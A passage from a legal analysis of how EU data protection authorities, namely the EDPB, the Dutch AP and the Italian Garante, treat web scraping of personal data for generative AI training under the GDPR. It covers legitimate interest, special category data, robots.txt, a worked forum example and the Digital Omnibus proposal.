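The taskforce divided the processing into five stages, which another law firm, Philip Lee, lists as collecting the training data, pre-processing it (for example by filtering), training, handling prompts and output, and training on users' prompts. A developer needs a legal basis for each stage. OpenAI may have a good reason to process a question that someone types into ChatGPT, but that reason does not justify copying a stranger's blog to train the model.

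OpenAI relied on legitimate interest for scraping. The taskforce's preliminary view was that safeguards could tip the balancing test in the developer's favour. According to William Fry, its examples included setting precise collection criteria, excluding certain categories of data and sources such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. The developer would have to prove that these measures work.

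The taskforce was as strict as the AP on special category data. The fact that anyone can read a post does not show that the person concerned manifestly made the data public. But as Philip Lee notes, the taskforce also admitted that developers could hardly examine so much data case by case. *The Data Brief*, from 5 Essex Chambers, suggests automated filtering. A filter can remove many sensitive posts, but it can't tell whether the author of a remaining one meant to reach the public, so developers still could not really apply the taskforce's test.

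### Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024, the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a formal opinion, noting that the national authorities had no common position on AI models. The EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) in December, about ten weeks after the Court of Justice had accepted in the tennis association case that commercial interests can be legitimate. The EDPB gives three examples of interests that may be legitimate: developing a chatbot to assist users, detecting fraud, and improving the detection of threats to computer systems. The Utrecht company's plan to sell a chatbot fits the first example.

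The necessity test is harder to pass. Under the EDPB's analysis, a developer fails it if it could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data. Otherwise, the developer still has to show that the amount of personal data it uses is proportionate. For language models, the EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones as one safeguard. A developer that could easily do this will struggle to explain why it needs the real names.

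The balancing test depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB considers whether they published the data themselves, what privacy settings the website offered, whether they have any relationship with the developer, and whether they know the data are online. A developer can't create a reasonable expectation of AI training just by mentioning it in its privacy policy.

If the balance still favours the people concerned, the developer can add safeguards. It could wait between collecting the data and training on them, so that people have time to object, or let anyone opt out without giving a reason. It could also leave out websites that use robots.txt to refuse scraping. Like the AP, the EDPB counts a measure as a safeguard only if the GDPR does not already require it.

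The opinion also covers models that a developer has already trained without a valid legal basis. An authority can fine the developer or order it to delete the unlawful data. If that is impossible, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset or even the model, as long as this is proportionate. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

- The developer keeps using a model that still contains personal data. Authorities assess this case by case, and the original breach counts against the developer if it relies on legitimate interest again.
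- Another company deploys such a model. It should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks.
- The developer has anonymised the model. As the AP also accepts, the earlier breach then has no effect on later use. But the chance of extracting someone's data from the model, or of getting them in reply to a query, must be insignificant.

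The AP drew on this opinion in 2025 but went further by ruling out the use of a model if the company finds that the training data included special category data. The EDPB had not considered such breaches. If a legal basis was missing, the EDPB would weigh how serious the breach was and whether filters stop the model from outputting personal data. Italian law may also be stricter. The EDPB points to Article 2-decies of the Italian data protection code, which bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

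### The 2026 draft guidelines

In a July 2026 draft, the EDPB applied these tests to scraping for generative AI. The consultation closed on 30 October, and in mid-November the EDPB still listed only the July version. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, had urged it to "go further". The privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), thought major changes to the draft were unlikely.

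Like the AP, the EDPB almost rules out consent as a legal basis for scraping. Scrapers can rely on legitimate interest instead, even for a general-purpose model whose exact uses they have not yet decided. The EDPB recommends that they state the model's objective, including whether it is commercial.

The EDPB also states that data minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. This is more permissive than the AP's 2024 guidelines, under which it seemed that only very targeted scraping could be lawful. But the EDPB shares the AP's concern about scale, and thinks that narrowing the collection criteria may be crucial for passing the necessity test. A developer that scrapes without any criteria would probably fail that test.

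Before scraping, the developer should consider using synthetic (artificially generated) data and list the data it plans to collect. It should filter out data it does not need, such as bank transactions and locations, where this can be separated from the rest. It should also skip sites that typically contain sensitive information or are used mainly by children. During collection, it should use filters that recognise phone numbers and social security numbers by their format.

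In Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs object that these duties assume knowledge the developer may not have. The EDPB concedes that a developer may not know what an untargeted crawl will collect, yet expects it to decide in advance what to exclude. This criticism of the inventory is fair, but it is less convincing for a forum for cancer patients, which a developer can recognise and skip without reading every post.

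The developer must also inform people about the scraping, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer scrapes social media pages and forums going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, and may publish a notice on its website instead of contacting everyone. In another, a developer collects two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their names and email addresses, and must inform each of them.

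Two further examples deal with the balancing test. A company that collects public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, without protecting the data or limiting malicious use, cannot rely on legitimate interest (Example 6). By contrast, the developer of a text system will generally pass if it does all of the following (Example 7):

- It uses only freely accessible content that the people concerned have manifestly made public.
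- It uses only content that is in the public domain or whose rights holders have not opted out of text and data mining.
- It limits memorisation, the model's tendency to store and repeat passages from its training data, and restricts problematic output.
- It helps people exercise their rights and names its sources in a public privacy policy.

Example 7 is narrower than it looks. Its phrase "manifestly made public" also appears in the strict exception for special category data, and on most forums people write about others as well as themselves. A developer that meets only some of the conditions might still pass, but the EDPB gives no example of this. Privacy World also criticises the copyright condition, because whether a scraper has infringed a website operator's rights is a matter for the civil courts, not data protection authorities.

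### When a website operator objects

The EDPB also wants developers to exclude websites whose operators clearly oppose scraping, for example through a login, robots.txt or a CAPTCHA. Opinion 28/2024 gave respecting robots.txt as an example of an extra safeguard, but the draft lists it under data minimisation, which is mandatory for every controller. Obeying the file might therefore not count as an extra safeguard, and a developer that ignores it would have trouble showing that it needed the data.

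A platform operator's objection to scraping also affects the balancing test. In the EDPB's Example 4, people upload data to an open platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen, so they can reasonably expect developers to scrape the data for AI. In Example 5, the platform uses robots.txt and a CAPTCHA and states that it does not allow the use of its users' data for AI development, so its users cannot reasonably expect scraping for that purpose.

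A robots.txt file still can't stop a bot, but under the EDPB's draft, an authority could cite it against a developer who ignored it. This makes the Garante's advice more useful to operators. They still don't have to act, and the EDPB agrees with the AP that the lack of a robots.txt file is not consent. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements*, sees the draft as important guidance for platform operators.

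In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Sally-Anne Hinfey, legal chief at Zyte, which sells scraping services, argues that turning robots.txt, a rudimentary 30-year-old standard, into a legal barrier will disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte has an obvious interest in the outcome. Still, a site's operator writes the file, not the people whose data are on the site, so a large platform could bar every other developer and keep its users' posts for its own models, whatever the users want.

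### Special category data collected by accident

The AP had declined to apply *GC and Others*, the judgment that lets search engines deal with sensitive pages when someone complains, directly to AI developers. The EDPB thinks the judgment can be relevant to them if they meet four conditions:

1. The processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
2. The developer collects special category data only incidentally and residually, never intentionally.
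3. It is difficult or impossible for the developer to tell whether and to what extent it is collecting such data, and so to prevent this.
4. The developer takes measures within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities" to prevent the dissemination of such data.

The measures cover the whole life of the model. The developer has to filter before collection and delete any special category data as soon as it identifies them, including when someone plausibly points them out. It has to filter the model's output, keep monitoring the model after release, and test whether users can extract such data from it. It must be able to prove that these measures work. The EDPB stresses that this is not a general exemption from Article 9.

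White's *EDPB discusses draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines* quotes Gwendal Le Grand, deputy head of the EDPB's secretariat, who puts the draft's position more simply. He says incidental collection is not unlawful if the developer takes certain measures to prevent the data from spreading. The draft is stricter because it also requires measures to prevent collection.

The draft nevertheless clearly departs from the AP's 2025 position that developers must check for an exception before they scrape. The AP mainly objected that developers could not reliably remove particular data from a trained model. The EDPB accepts that this is still difficult, but would allow output filters for now. In the longer term, it expects developers to consider techniques that make a model "unlearn" data.

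Like the AP, Privacy World finds the comparison with search engines weak because a filter leaves the data in the model. This overstates the difference a little, since Google also only hides the information. When it removes a link from the results for someone's name, the page stays online and can still appear in other searches. But anyone can check whether the link still appears under the name, while a user might get around a model's filter by rewording a question. The EDPB's position therefore depends heavily on how well the filters work.

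### One forum under all three positions

Suppose the Utrecht company now wants to train its text model on a single public forum about home renovation instead of copying thousands of forums. The forum has no robots.txt file, no CAPTCHA and no rules about AI. Most posts are about plaster and floorboards, but one user mentions a neighbour who needs a stairlift because of multiple sclerosis.

The Garante's advice is for the forum's operator, who may decide to leave the forum open. It remains unresolved whether the company may scrape the forum.

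Under the AP's 2024 guidelines, read together with the tennis association judgment, the company's commercial aim is no obstacle, and copying one forum is far more targeted than its original plan. The stairlift post is a bigger problem, because the neighbour did not publish it and the AP applies the stricter rules to the whole database. Unless the company reliably filters out such posts during collection, the AP would probably consider the scraping unlawful.

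The EDPB would accept the chatbot as a possible legitimate interest, but might ask why the company needs usernames. It is less clear what the forum's users could expect, because although nobody has prohibited scraping, they haven't been warned about it. For the stairlift post, the company could invoke the four conditions if it had filtered for health data, deleted the post on finding it, and filtered the chatbot's answers. It would also have to argue that developing a commercial chatbot is similar enough to running a search engine. With all these precautions, it would have a reasonable chance of succeeding.

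Now the operator adds a robots.txt file that disallows all bots except those of search engines. The Garante considers this a voluntary measure that the company's bot can technically ignore. Under the AP's guidelines, a company that ignores the file loses a safeguard that could have counted in its favour, and it still has to deal with the stairlift post.

The EDPB's answer changes the most, because the company should now leave the forum out. If it scrapes the forum anyway, it will have to explain why it could not use renovation sites whose operators don't object. The effect on users' expectations is smaller than in Example 5, because the EDPB links that effect to whether users know about the ban, and few people look at robots.txt files. The operator could therefore strengthen its users' position by also stating the ban in the forum's rules. A robots.txt file that names only GPTBot would be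 less effective, because it is not clearly an objection to the Utrecht company's bot.

| | Garante (May 2024) | AP (May 2024) | EDPB (draft, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Website operators | Private scrapers | Private organisations that scrape, or reuse scraped data, for generative AI |
| Question answered | How can operators hinder scraping? | When can private scraping be lawful? | How can developers comply with the GDPR? |
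| Purely commercial interest | No position | Not legitimate, until the Court ruled otherwise in October 2024 | Can be legitimate |
| Untargeted scraping | No position | Apparently never lawful | No outright ban, but narrow criteria may be crucial |
| Legal force | Voluntary advice | Not binding | Not binding, and still a draft |

### The Digital Omnibus

The AI training amendment that the member states backed on 21 October 2026 is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The amendment, a new Article 88bis, would expressly allow developers to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The privacy organisation noyb fears that the developer's interest would then automatically prevail, with no meaningful new safeguards (*AI*, 2026). According to the law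 firm Slaughter and May, the package would also create an explicit legal basis for residual special category data, subject to robust safeguards, for which the EDPB's measures could serve as a reference (*Caught in the web*, 2026). The member states' version also provides for the use of sensitive data in AI training (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The package is not yet law. The European Parliament was still deeply divided in early October and will probably not settle its position until February 2027 (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).
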